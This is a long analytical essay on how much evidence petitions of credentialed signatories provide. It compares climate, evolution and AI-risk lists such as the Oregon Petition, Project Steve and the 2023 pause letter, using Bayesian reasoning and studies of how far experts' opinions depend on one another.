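# Petitions of credentialed signatories as evidence for contested claims

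## Which lists are compared, and what does each one claim?

A signatory list names people who have endorsed a fixed text, and its sponsor presents it to the public as a sign of expert opinion. Campaigns on disputed scientific questions have produced many of these lists. Some sponsors want readers to conclude that the text is true, while others want only to show that qualified people dispute the received view. Critics tend to make the same few complaints: that the signers work in the wrong fields, that nobody checked the names, that almost anyone could agree with the wording, or that the total is small compared with the number of people who could have signed. Each complaint implies a test that readers can apply to any list, including one whose conclusion they share.

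This report applies those tests to five lists. Signers of the Oregon Petition (1998) oppose action on global warming. Signers of "A Scientific Dissent from Darwinism" (2001; the "Dissent list") express doubt about evolution. Project Steve (2003) is a pro-evolution parody of such lists. The pause letter and the Statement on AI Risk, both from spring 2023, concern the dangers of artificial intelligence.

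### Global warming: the Oregon Petition

In December 1997, governments meeting in Kyoto, Japan, agreed on a treaty to limit greenhouse gas emissions. Arthur Robinson, president of a small research group called the Oregon Institute of Science and Medicine, circulated a petition against the treaty in 1998 and again in 2007. The petition came with a cover letter from Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, and an article on carbon dioxide formatted like those in the Academy's own journal. The Academy's council publicly denied any connection with the petition and said that no peer-reviewed journal had published the article.

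Signers urge the US government to reject the Kyoto agreement and similar proposals, arguing that limits on greenhouse gases would harm the environment, science and human welfare. They also say that there is "no convincing scientific evidence" that human emissions are causing catastrophic heating or will in the foreseeable future, and that extra carbon dioxide benefits plants and animals.

Robinson's group asked only that signers have an academic degree, and a bachelor's degree in science was enough. The organisers said about 17,100 of the original signers had scientific training. In 2013 the petition's website listed 31,487 names, of whom 9,029 held a PhD and 12,715 had a bachelor's degree or its equivalent. The petition is addressed to the US government, but its promoters have mostly used the list to argue about the state of scientific opinion. Seitz was still citing it in 2006 as proof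 that scientists had reached no consensus on warming, and the Nongovernmental International Panel on Climate Change, a group that disputes man-made warming, devoted an appendix of its 2009 report to the petition.

### Evolution: the Dissent list and Project Steve

The Discovery Institute is a Seattle think tank that promotes intelligent design, the view that an intelligent cause explains some features of living things better than undirected natural processes do. In 2001 the institute answered *Evolution*, a series on the American public broadcaster PBS, with an advertisement titled *A Scientific Dissent from Darwinism*. The advertisement ran in The New York Review of Books, The New Republic and The Weekly Standard, according to the National Association of Science Writers' *Supporting Evolution*. In its introduction, the sponsors objected to the claim that "virtually every reputable scientist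 in the world" supports Darwinian evolution, and they presented their signers as living testimony against it.

The text is two sentences long. Signers say they are "skeptical of claims" that random mutation and natural selection can account for the complexity of life, and that people should examine the evidence for Darwinian theory carefully.

A hostile blog post, Why Evolution Is True's *The Discovery Institute’s “Scientific Dissent from Darwinism” not so scientific* (2019), gives the eligibility rule in full. A signer needs either a PhD in a scientific field, including mathematics, engineering and computer science, or an MD and a post as professor of medicine. So the Dissent list has much stricter formal requirements than the Oregon Petition, and it is much shorter. Bruce Chapman, the institute's founder, found 100 scientists with PhDs for the first version, according to a press release,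 the Discovery Institute's *Skepticism About Darwinian Evolution Grows* (2019). The institute reported 300 names in 2004 and over 700 in 2007. In February 2019 one of its officers gave a figure of 1,043 to a reporter for The College Fix's *More than 1,000 scientists sign ‘dissent from Darwinism’ statement*. The institute published another edition, the Discovery Institute's *A Scientific Dissent from Darwinism* (2023), in May of that year, so the present total is probably somewhat higher.

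The institute soon used the list in disputes over school science. In 2002 Stephen Meyer, who founded the institute's Center for Science and Culture, presented it to the Ohio Board of Education as evidence of a genuine controversy over Darwinian evolution. At hearings in Kansas in 2005 he cited it again as evidence of "significant scientific dissent from Darwinism" that students ought to hear about. This is a larger claim than the one in the advertisement. A hundred names prove that some scientists dissent, but showing that there is a controversy within science also requires evidence of what all the other scientists think.

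The National Center for Science Education (NCSE), an American nonprofit that defends the teaching of evolution and climate science in public schools, had by then received many requests for a counter-list of thousands of scientists. Its staff refused. NCSE's *Project Steve* argues that such a list would mislead the public into thinking that the side with more names wins a scientific question. On 16 February 2003, the staff instead launched a list that only scientists named Steve could join. According to NCSE's *Ten years of Project Steve*, a signer must hold a PhD or the equivalent and have the first name Steve or a cognate such as Stephanie, Stefan or Esteban. The name honours Stephen Jay Gould, a palaeontologist and NCSE supporter who died in 2002.

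Signers affirm that evolution is a well-supported principle of biology and that living things share a common ancestry. They see "no serious scientific doubt" that evolution occurred or that natural selection plays a large part in it. They also call it "scientifically inappropriate and pedagogically irresponsible" to introduce creationism, including intelligent design, into public-school science.

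NCSE had meant to stop its joke list at 100 names but opened with 220, most of them gathered in about a month, according to NCSE's *Project Steve Frequently Asked Questions*. Eugenie Scott, then NCSE's executive director, announced the thousandth Steve at the annual meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, where she had launched the project six years earlier, according to Science News' *AAAS*. The 1,500th Steve, an anthropologist at Vanderbilt University, joined on 12 February 2025, according to NCSE's *Project Steve* (2025). The count in NCSE's *List of Steves* was 1,509 on 16 December 2025.

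NCSE uses the list mainly to undercut other lists. Its staff hope that a reporter who receives a list of scientists against evolution will ask how many of them are called Steve. Because only about 1% of Americans have a qualifying name, each Steve is supposed to stand for about a hundred scientists. Some of the press adopted this conversion. Mirsky's *Count On Steves to Defend Darwin*, for example, presented the thousandth Steve as a proxy for roughly 100,000 scientists. NCSE offers the signatures as evidence of what scientists think, not as evidence that evolution happened, and remarks in its FAQ that "science is not conducted by voting".

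### Artificial intelligence: the pause letter and the Statement on AI Risk

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Its open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), is dated 22 March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable language model. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), FLI staff wrote the letter in consultation with several AI experts, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the other signers saw it only when FLI asked them to sign.

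The signers call on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories will not stop. They argue that AI systems with human-competitive intelligence "can pose profound risks to society and humanity", and they want developers to use the pause to agree on shared safety rules.

The FLI letter did not require signatories to have credentials. FLI wrote personally to hundreds of researchers and people in industry before publication, but the letter's page also has a form that lets anyone add a name. Some people used it to add false names, which FLI had to remove in the first days. Kahn (2023) reported in Fortune that the letter had more than 1,100 signatories when it became news on 29 March.

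Sources disagree about how many people signed FLI's letter. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a student paper for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, puts the total at over 50,000 in less than two months. FLI's own figures are far lower. A year after the letter came out, FLI executive Anthony Aguirre wrote of "more than 30,000 individuals" in *The Pause Letter* (2024), and in 2026 the counter on the letter's page stood at 31,810. The counter is the better authority, since the student paper is not peer reviewed and Aguirre had every reason to use the larger number if it was sound. Perhaps the higher figure included submissions that FLI had not yet checked, though that is a guess.

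FLI wanted the letter to influence policy. In its answers to questions, it described the letter as a way to "channel the political will" for regulation, and it reported with satisfaction that UNESCO had used the letter to press member states on AI ethics. FLI also drew a conclusion about opinion from the letter, which Aguirre wrote in a retrospective represented "widespread and rapidly growing concern".

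The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, published its own statement on 30 May 2023. No single event prompted it. CAIS explains in *Statement on AI Risk* that experts found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a short text would open up discussion and make it common knowledge how many of them shared the worry. The statement is one 22-word sentence. Signers hold that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and they put that risk in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. They don't commit to any probability, date or policy.

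CAIS sorts its signers into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures", so a congressman or a climate scientist could sign, but under a separate label. It published no degree requirement and no total, either in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) or beside the names, so it provides no launch or current figure to compare with the other four lists. CAIS advertised who had signed: Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whom it described as the two most cited computer scientists; the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic; and people who wrote the standard textbooks. It also said that leaders from Meta had not signed.

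The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) came to claim more for this list over time, much as the Discovery Institute did for its own. The statement's page refers to a growing number of concerned experts, which the names do show. Later, *AI Safety Newsletter 65* from CAIS described the statement as "intended to establish a consensus about risks from AI". A list of people who agreed cannot establish a consensus about AI, or a controversy in Ohio, because it doesn't show what the rest of the field thinks.

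### Facts, forecasts and priorities

The five texts contain three kinds of claim, and most of the lists mix them. A claim about present fact is one that people can check against existing evidence. A forecast is about something that has not happened yet. A claim about priorities is about what people ought to do, or how much they ought to care, and it depends on values and costs as well as facts.

| List | Present fact | Forecast | Priority |
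|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon Petition | No convincing evidence that human emissions are causing catastrophic heating | Nor that they will in the foreseeable future | Reject the Kyoto treaty and similar limits |
| Dissent list | Doubt that mutation and selection account for life's complexity | None | Examine the evidence for Darwinian theory |
| Project Steve | Evolution occurred, and natural selection is a major mechanism | None | Keep creationism out of public-school science |
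| Pause letter | Laboratories are racing to build systems that nobody can reliably control | More powerful AI could do profound harm | Pause for at least six months |
| Statement on AI Risk | None | AI might cause human extinction | Rank the risk with pandemics and nuclear war |

It is well established that human emissions of greenhouse gases are heating the planet and that the harm grows with the heating. Even in 1998, the Academy's council held that the threat was "sufficient to merit prompt responses". The petition's factual claim conflicts with this, although its defenders can argue that it disputes only "catastrophic" warming. Its claim about Kyoto is separate, because someone could accept all of climate science and still think the treaty a bad deal.

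Evolution is at least as well established. Biologists do not seriously dispute common descent or the importance of natural selection. Read strictly, the Dissent text denies neither, but the institute that sponsors the list has used it to suggest that scientists are divided over evolution, and Project Steve is right to reject that claim.

Whether AI might cause human extinction is an open question. There is no past case to examine, and prominent researchers disagree. Even an answer would not settle what to do, because two people who put the same probability on disaster could still disagree about a six-month pause if one thought it would only help less careful developers catch up. The laboratories did not pause, and a year later Aguirre complained that they had, if anything, sped up.

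### Why the settled cases matter

Tests of signatory lists need to be tried on lists already known to be sound or misleading, just as a new blood test is tried on people whose diagnosis is established. The Oregon Petition and the Dissent list mislead about established science, and Project Steve does not, so we can check whether a test gives low scores to only the first two. If a test gives the pause letter a low score, nobody can yet tell whether that score is correct.

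A list's length is not a reliable test of its claim. The Oregon Petition has 31,487 names, about twenty-one times as many as Project Steve's 1,509, so anyone who judged by length would back the wrong list. For the same reason, the pause letter's 31,810 names are almost no evidence of whether its signers are right.

There are only three settled cases, and two of them come from the same dispute. Project Steve is also unusual among sound lists because its creators built it to expose the weaknesses of such lists. A critic who already knows that the Oregon Petition is wrong can always find some feature of it to call the warning sign. The harder problem is that all three settled cases are mainly about present facts. A chemist who signed a statement about warming in 1998 could have read the evidence, whereas an AI researcher who signs a statement about extinction has to extrapolate from existing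 systems to future ones. A test might therefore sort the older lists perfectly and still be a poor guide to the two from 2023.

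## How can a signature count as evidence?

Many scientists would say that a signature can't count as evidence. NCSE's staff, who run a signatory list themselves, insist that voting has no place in science, and physicists tell a story that makes the same point. In 1931 opponents of relativity published a German booklet called *Hundert Autoren gegen Einstein* (A Hundred Authors Against Einstein). According to a 2013 blog post, Weekly Science Quiz's *A Hundred Authors Against Einstein*, the booklet contains short essays by 28 authors, excerpts from 19 more, and a list of 53 other people who opposed the theory. If that count is right, over half of the hundred contributed only their names. The essays were also weak. According to Design World, an engineering magazine, some authors still relied on the ether, a medium that physicists had once thought light needed to travel through, and one ignored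 Einstein's explanation of a long-standing anomaly in Mercury's orbit.

Einstein is supposed to have answered that if he were wrong, one author would have been enough, but the attribution is shaky. According to a note on the booklet's page at the Internet Archive, *The Ultimate Quotable Einstein* cites only Stephen Hawking's *A Brief History of Time* (1988) for it. Hawking was writing 57 years after the booklet appeared and 33 years after Einstein's death, and the wording varies between retellings. Einstein's reply to a public meeting against relativity in 1920 is better documented. According to the Einstein Papers' *German Anti-Relativists*, he invited anyone brave enough to face a scientific forum to present their objections there.

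Both replies are sound advice to physicists, who can check whether an objection works, but most people cannot. The philosopher Alvin Goldman points out in *Experts* (2001) that much of an expert's argument consists of "esoteric" statements, which a novice cannot check, and that a novice is also badly placed to judge how well the evidence supports the conclusion. Even if one of the hundred authors had found a fatal flaw in relativity, a lay reader in 1931 could not have recognised it. John Hardwig, quoted in Alves and Posselt's *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, concluded in 1985 that it is sometimes rational to accept uncritically what an authority tells us.

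Goldman is more hopeful. He thinks that a novice who lacks an expert's reasons may still have reasons to believe that the expert's are good, and he lists five sources of evidence: the arguments each side offers, agreement from other experts, credentials and other appraisals, signs of bias, and past track records. A signatory list provides evidence of agreement and, if the sponsor checked them, of credentials. To conclude from the list that the claim is true, a reader has to infer the state of expert opinion from the names and then the truth of the claim from expert opinion, and either inference can fail even if the other is sound.

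### A thousand names from a million people

The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is the probability of finding it if a claim is true, divided by the probability of finding it if the claim is false. By Bayes' rule, a reader should multiply her previous odds on the claim by this ratio. Suppose a geologist warns that a slope is unstable, and she would give this warning with probability 0.8 if it were unstable and 0.2 if it were not. The ratio is 4, so a reader who began at even odds should move to odds of 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however impressive the evidence looks.

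Suppose an organiser wants 1,000 qualified people to sign a statement. The base population, meaning everyone eligible to sign, asked or not, is 1,000,000. Of these people, 1% would sign if the statement were true and 0.3% if it were false.

| | If the claim is true | If the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Share willing to sign | 1% | 0.3% |
| People willing to sign | 10,000 | 3,000 |
| Can the organiser find 1,000? | Yes | Yes |

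The organiser will almost certainly get her thousand signatures whether the claim is true or false, so the list's existence has a likelihood ratio close to 1. The reader therefore learns almost nothing about the claim from it, even if every signer is real, competent and sincere.

The rate of agreement would help, because it is more than three times as high if the claim is true. Suppose a pollster picked 1,000 of the million at random, asked them all whether they would sign, and found ten who would. She would expect about ten if the claim were true and about three if it were false, and the likelihood ratio for exactly ten is roughly 160. Those ten names would be strong evidence because the pollster also knows that the other 990 people declined. An open call lacks that information, so even a thousand names from one are almost no evidence.

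The organiser's list has a selection effect, a distortion caused by collecting and showing only some opinions, in this case the agreeing ones. It is like a record of coin tosses with every tail deleted. Readers also cannot assume that everyone missing from the list is an opponent. Some disagree, but others never heard of the campaign, agreed but did not bother to sign, or never sign anything.

These numbers were chosen to produce a useless list. If the organiser needed 5,000 names and could reach everybody, she would succeed only if the claim were true, so the list would be very strong evidence. The same holds if she needs 1,000 names from a base population of 200,000, since 2,000 people would be willing to sign if the claim were true and only 600 if it were false. A list becomes uninformative when even a false claim would attract more supporters than the organiser needs. Readers seldom know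 whether this is the case for a real list, because they would need both rates and the size of the base population, and sponsors rarely publish any of these. Sponsors can also choose a target to suit the number of signatures they have.

The effort needed to collect the signatures also matters a little. To find 1,000 signers, the organiser has to reach one in ten of the willing people if the claim is true and one in three if it is false. A hurried campaign with no money might reach one in ten but not one in three, so its success is weak evidence that there are many supporters. A campaign with months to spare and a large mailing list could reach either share, so its success is not even weak evidence.

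### Leaders and followers

Even if a reader knows that most experts agree, which the list alone doesn't show, she still has to decide how far their agreement supports the claim. Goldman argues that an additional expert doesn't necessarily add evidence, even if he is reliable. His first example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers are exactly as reliable as the guru, since they hold the same opinions, but someone who already knows the guru's opinion learns nothing from theirs. Similarly, hearing a rumour from a fourth person doesn't make it more credible if all four got it from the same source.

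Goldman then gives a proof. Let X and Y be two experts who both believe a claim H. The likelihood ratio for X's belief alone is

P(X believes H, if H is true) / P(X believes H, if H is false).

To get the ratio for both beliefs together, the reader multiplies this by a second fraction:

P(Y believes H, if X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, if X does and H is false).

The second fraction measures what Y adds. Suppose X is the geologist with a ratio of 4, and Y is her colleague. If he surveys the slope separately and is as reliable as she is, his fraction is also 4 and their combined ratio is 16. If he believes whatever she does, his fraction is 1 divided by 1, and the combined ratio stays at 4. If he repeats only some of her opinions, say 40% of them, without regard to whether they are right, his fraction is 0.4 divided by 0.4, which is again 1. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating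 reflector". Y therefore adds support only if he is more likely to agree with X when she is right than when she is wrong, which requires more than independence of mind in the ordinary sense.

Y can do that in two ways. He can bypass X altogether, for instance by running his own experiment, or he can test X's reasons and look for objections that X never considered. If the colleague checks the first geologist's work, and would endorse it 90% of the time when it is right and 60% when it is wrong, his fraction is 1.5 and the pair are worth 6, which is well short of 16 but more than 4.

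Goldman accepts that scientists usually criticise one another enough to be partly independent, so near-unanimous agreement in a field deserves weight. He objects to deciding by numbers when both sides have substantial support, since the smaller group may be more reliable and less dependent on its leaders. He says a novice would not be entitled to side with creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists. This assumes, as he states in a footnote, that creationists depend more heavily on their opinion leaders. The assumption is plausible, but a novice can use it only if she knows something about how both groups form their beliefs, and a list of names does not include that information.

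To get around this difficulty, the philosopher John Pollock suggested treating experts' opinions as independent of one another unless there is evidence to the contrary, so that the number of experts who agree still counts as evidence. Goldman replies that independence is a poor default because people in the same field very often learn from the same third parties. This seems right, and the default is even worse for signatory lists, because everyone on a list has endorsed a text that somebody else wrote. If the article enclosed with the Oregon Petition was wrong, any chemists who signed because it persuaded them would all have been wrong too.

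### Can followers add anything?

In *When experts disagree*, David Coady (2007) rejects Goldman's principle that wholly dependent opinions add nothing and offers a qualified defence of "going by the numbers". As Alves and Posselt explain his argument, followers may know very little about the weather and still be good judges of meteorologists. If sensible people who know a forecaster's record all defer to her, a newcomer has more reason to trust the forecast than if he had heard it from her alone.

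For example, suppose a reader thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be a real expert, who is right 90% of the time, or a guesser, who is right 50% of the time. The forecast then has a likelihood ratio of 0.7 to 0.3, or about 2.3. She then learns that a local farmer, who would follow 80% of real experts but only 20% of guessers, follows this forecaster. The ratio roughly doubles, to 4.6. More followers who are as shrewd as the farmer and choose independently would push it towards 9, the ratio for a known expert. Even a million followers couldn't push it higher, because none of them has independent evidence about the weather.

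So Coady is right that deference can be informative, but Goldman's algebra still holds. From the reader's point of view, the farmer is more likely to agree with the forecaster when she is right than when she is wrong, so he is not a non-discriminating reflector. Coady shows that fewer followers fit that description than Goldman's guru example suggests.

Jennifer Lackey reached a similar conclusion in 2013 by a different route. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* illustrates Lackey's argument with a student who peeks at three classmates' answers in a logic exam. Anna has one answer, Beth and Chad have the other, and Chad copied his from Beth. If Chad considered whether Beth was reliable, or double-checked her answer, his dependence was "autonomous" and his agreement adds some support. His agreement adds nothing if he merely parroted her, but Lackey thinks his irrationality explains this without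 a special rule against counting dependent opinions, because someone who merely parrots Beth is not her epistemic peer, meaning her equal in evidence and ability.

Barnett replies with a case in which nobody is irrational. Dawn sexes chickens by their head movements, and millions of other people do it by the way chickens strut. Both methods are 90% reliable, and nobody misapplies them. Dawn judges a passing chicken to be female, and the millions all judge it to be male. An onlooker should be undecided, since one of two equally reliable methods has failed and the number of people using each doesn't matter. Barnett proposes that agreement adds nothing if an outsider could have predicted it with certainty. This rule also fits Lackey's careful copier, because nobody could be sure beforehand that Chad would judge Beth reliable.

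Barnett's argument is the stronger one in this exchange, and his rule can be extended to signatory lists, although he does not discuss them. Before opening the list, a reader can predict with certainty that everyone on it agrees with the text, but she cannot predict who signed or, if she knows how many people the sponsor asked, how many of them did. A person who signs because she trusts an eminent earlier signer gives readers a judgement about that signer, which may be useful, but does not give them another examination of the evidence.

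### How many opinions is a list worth?

Statisticians have a standard formula for discounting dependent opinions. Suppose that *n* experts each estimate some quantity, and that their errors all have the same variance *v*. If the errors are independent, the average of the estimates has a variance of *v*/*n*. If any two experts' errors have an average correlation of *r*, the variance of the average is *v*[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]/*n*, which is larger. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026), a paper on groups whose members influence one another, equates the two expressions to find how many independent experts would do as well:

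effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

If 1,000 opinions have a correlation *r* of 0.1, they count as about 10 independent opinions (1,000 divided by 100.9). However many people join, the effective number cannot exceed 1/*r*.

| Number of opinions | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.01 | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| 31,487 (as many as the Oregon Petition) | 31,487 | 99.7 | 10.0 | 2.0 |

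The bottom row has 30,000 more names than the row above, but at a correlation of 0.1 they add about a tenth of one independent opinion. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed more generally that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

Nobody has measured *r* for the signers of these lists, and it is hard to see how anyone could do so from the lists alone. The formula uses the correlation between people's errors, and experts who agree because they are all right do not have correlated errors. A list also contains only one answer to one question and leaves out the dissenters. Estimating the correlation requires many questions with known answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) does this for nine AI models that judged written statements. Their errors had an average correlation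 of 0.391, which made the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges, and the first five supplied 90% of that.

A single number also doesn't show where the dependence comes from. Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025), in *The problem of dependency*, distinguish shared evidence, shared background and direct conferring, any of which can produce the same pattern of agreement. They report that lay people tend to overlook how redundant sources become when they share evidence, but judge the effect of a shared background rather better. They also point out that dependence is sometimes an advantage. For example, a second reading from the same instrument can reassure a scientist that the instrument isn't just producing noise. Coady makes much the same point about forecasters.

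The formula also describes the error of an average, which a list does not contain. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a thousand experts all copy one source, and that otherwise each judges independently. The source and each expert are right 70% of the time. Any two experts then have a correlation of 0.1. If all thousand vote, the majority is right about 97% of the time, which is better than ten independent experts would do. But a unanimous vote is worth only one opinion, because a thousand independent experts would almost never all agree, so they almost certainly copied the source.

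*A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates fourteen advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If they judge independently, they will all be wrong together about once in 20 million cases. When their judgements are modestly correlated, this happens about once in 2,000. A signatory list always looks unanimous because the sponsor leaves out anyone who disagrees, so readers cannot treat its unanimity as a sign that the signatories copied one another.

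### What a list can establish

None of this matters much when a sponsor wants to refute the claim that no expert holds a certain view. If no biologist doubted that natural selection explains the complexity of life, no biologist would sincerely sign a text expressing that doubt. A single genuine signature therefore refutes the claim, and the likelihood ratio is arbitrarily large. The remark attributed to Einstein, that one is enough, fits this case rather well. The other 99 names only guard against the chance that the first is fake or that the signatory misread the text. Dependence among signatories is harmless too, since someone who adopted the view from others can still sincerely hold it.

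A petition can show that dissent exists without showing that it is common. The Discovery Institute's first hundred signers disprove the claim that every reputable scientist supports Darwinian evolution, but if there are hundreds of thousands of scientists, "virtually every" one could still support it. To show that dissent is common, a sponsor needs to know what share of scientists dissent, which usually requires a survey.

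A list of signatures can show how common a view is among specialists when they are few and their number is known. If 40 people in the world have published research on a question and 30 of them sign a statement about it, at least 75% of the specialists agree with the statement, provided that the signatures are genuine and the signers meant what the text says. If 1,000 people sign out of a million, agreement could be anywhere from 0.1% to 100%. The 30 specialists' agreement is still weaker evidence of the truth than of opinion in the field, because they may have learned from the same two teachers.

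## Do the signatories work in the relevant field?

Critics of a signatory list often begin with the signers' fields, because readers can check these without understanding the science. More Grumbine Science (2008), a science blog, used the Oregon Petition's own account of its signers to illustrate that non-professionals can weed out some sources. The idea is reasonable, since specialists are usually better than outsiders at telling whether a claim is true. Field relevance means how closely a signer's research bears on the claim, but most published counts use the subject of the signer's degree instead because it is easier to find out.

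### The engineers on the Oregon Petition

The organisers of the Oregon Petition published a table of their signers' fields and gave a reason for including each field. Dutch's *The Oregon Petition* quotes these reasons from an earlier version with 31,072 names. This section uses the later counts.

| Field | Signers | Share | Organisers' reason, in brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering and general science | 10,102 | 32% | Engineers maintain civilisation and the prosperity that environmental programmes need |
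| Physics and aerospace | 5,812 | 18% | They know the properties of gases, liquids and solids |
| Chemistry | 4,822 | 15% | They know how the molecules of air and Earth interact |
| Atmospheric, environmental and Earth sciences | 3,805 | 12% | They study the physical environment and its past |
| Medicine | 3,046 | 10% | They know what human beings need from their environment |
| Biochemistry, biology and agriculture | 2,965 | 9% | They know what living things need from theirs |
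| Computing and mathematics | 935 | 3% | The case for warming rests on computer projections |

Even the 12% in atmospheric, environmental and Earth sciences overstates the share of signers who work in the relevant field. According to Skeptical Science, a site that rebuts climate misinformation, the organisers' list of fields for this group includes astronomy, astrophysics and forestry. DeSmog's *The 30,000 Global Warming Petition is Easily-Debunked Propaganda* counts 39 signers in climatology, 113 in atmospheric science and 341 in meteorology, the specialties closest to the question. Together they make up 1.6% of all signers.

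Signers with a degree in the relevant field don't necessarily do research in it either. In 2001 *Scientific American* sampled 30 signers who claimed a doctorate in a climate-related science. Eleven said they still agreed with the petition, according to the passage quoted in Snopes' *Over 30,000 Scientists Declare Climate Change a Hoax?* Of those eleven, one was an active climate researcher, two others had relevant expertise, and eight had signed after an informal evaluation.

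The organisers' reasons for including each field vary widely in quality. Their reason for including physicists is the best, because the greenhouse effect is physics and many climate scientists trained as physicists. Their reason for including programmers depends on the false claim that the case for man-made warming rests entirely on computer projections. In the nineteenth century, scientists measured how carbon dioxide absorbs heat, and thermometers have recorded the warming since.

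The organisers defend counting engineers and physicians by citing skills "required to maintain modern civilization". An engineer may well have such skills, but they don't help her judge whether greenhouse gases are heating the planet. They are more useful for judging the petition's other claim, that limits on emissions would harm human welfare. Someone who has run a power station knows something about the cost of replacing it, and may be able to judge that cost better than a climatologist can, but the promoters don't mostly use the total to support that claim.

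Dutch replies that engineers are exactly as qualified to comment on climate change as climatologists are to design a bridge. DeSmog similarly compares relying on the signers to seeing a dermatologist about chest pains. Both analogies go a little too far, since judging a published argument is easier than designing a bridge or treating a heart. A chemist with a free month could learn a good deal of climate science, but the list doesn't show which chemists have done so. Dutch also overstates the share of engineers, writing that they are nearly half the signers when the organisers' table puts them at just under a third.

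### Biologists for and against Darwin

The Dissent list is easier to examine because the Discovery Institute printed a field or a post beside each name, although some of the affiliations are misleading. In *Doubting Darwinism through Creative License* (NCSE, 2001), Evans counted 41 biologists, 16 chemists, 15 physicists and astronomers, 10 medical professionals, 8 mathematicians and a few people from other fields among the first 103 signers. More than half of the 41 biologists were biochemists. Critics sometimes claim that fewer than a fifth of the first signers were biologists, which is correct only if biochemists don't count as biologists.

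Supporters of the list treat its breadth as a strength. TalkOrigins' *Claim CA111.1*, an entry in a catalogue of creationist arguments, records their boast of more than 300 scientists "from all disciplines". By February 2006 the list had 514 names. Chang's New York Times article *Few Biologists but Many Evangelicals Sign Anti-Evolution Petition* (2006) reported the institute's own breakdown: 128 signers with degrees in the biological sciences, 26 in biochemistry, 76 chemists, 75 engineers and 63 physicists. The often-repeated figure of "a quarter" biologists leaves out the biochemists; including them makes it 30%. The institute's John West attacked the article, but *John West's attempt at "swift-boating" sinks* (2006), a post on the pro-evolution blog The Panda's Thumb, argues that he confirmed its main facts.

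If Evans and the institute classified people in roughly the same way, most of the growth came from outside biology. Between 2001 and 2006 the list gained 411 people, of whom about 113 were biologists or biochemists and 71 were engineers. The list had started with only four engineers.

NCSE has given two figures for the share of biologists in Project Steve. In its answers to common questions, it gives "about two thirds", without a date or a definition. When Chang asked in 2006, its staff counted again and found 381 biologists, or 54%, including those in anatomy, anthropology and biochemistry. Adding medicine, forestry and agriculture raised the share to 61%. The older figure may be based on a still broader definition, or the earliest Steves may have included a higher share of biologists. The 54% figure is preferable because NCSE explained what it had counted.

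David Bailey later applied the same filter to both lists, keeping only signers with a doctorate or a job in a core field such as genetics, ecology, zoology or geology. NCSE quotes his results for 2012, and Science Meets Religion's *Dissenters from evolution* (2023) gives later results using a slightly longer list of fields.

| Year | Dissent list | Project Steve | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 40% of 103 | Not yet launched | Evans |
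| 2006 | 30% of 514 | 54% of about 700 | Each list's sponsor |
| 2012 | 31% of 840 | 59% of 1,202 | Bailey |
| 2022 | 28% of 1,187 | 55% of 1,486 | Bailey |

In every count that covered both lists, Project Steve had about twice the Dissent list's share of scientists in relevant fields. By Bailey's count, 334 people in core fields had signed the Dissent list by 2022, and over 40% of Project Steve's signatories worked in other fields, so the two lists don't divide into experts and amateurs as critics sometimes suggest.

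Critics also tend to hold the two lists to different standards. Evans noted that few of the 2001 signers came from the parts of biology that study whole organisms and populations, where most research on evolution takes place, and he recognised none as a prominent contributor to the debate about natural selection. Chang found that few of the 128 biologists did research that would directly address the history of life. These criticisms are fair, but the 54% for Project Steve includes anatomists and biophysicists, many of whom don't study evolution either. A consistent comparison would use the stricter count for both lists.

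Filtering by field gives odd results for some individuals. Bailey had to remove Stephen Hawking and the Nobel laureates Steven Weinberg and Steven Chu from Project Steve because all three were physicists. The same rule removes Philip Skell, a chemist and member of the National Academy of Sciences, from the Dissent list. It keeps Thomas Marshall, who had a doctorate in environmental ecology but worked as director of public works in Delaware, Ohio.

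James Tour, a chemist at Rice University who built a car out of a single molecule, shows why adjacent expertise is hard to assess. He told Chang that his work had taught him how difficult it is to manoeuvre atoms and molecules, so he found it hard to believe that random processes had produced the machinery of cells. Tour knows far more than most biologists about assembling molecules by hand. But evolution works on huge populations that copy themselves over very long periods, so the difficulty of his work is little evidence of what evolution can produce.

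### Counting papers instead of degrees

William Anderegg and colleagues tried to measure research directly in *Expert credibility in climate change* (Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, 2010). They collected the names of 1,372 climate researchers who had contributed to the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body, or had signed public statements for or against its main conclusions. They then counted each person's climate publications and ranked those who had at least 20.

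Researchers unconvinced by the IPCC's conclusions made up 2% of the 50 most published researchers, 3% of the top 100 and 2.5% of the top 200. About 80% of the whole unconvinced group had fewer than 20 climate publications, compared with less than 10% of the convinced group. Counting climate publications is a better test of whether someone works in the field than the Oregon Petition's table of degrees, because it excludes a meteorology graduate who went into insurance and includes a physicist who has spent her career studying clouds.

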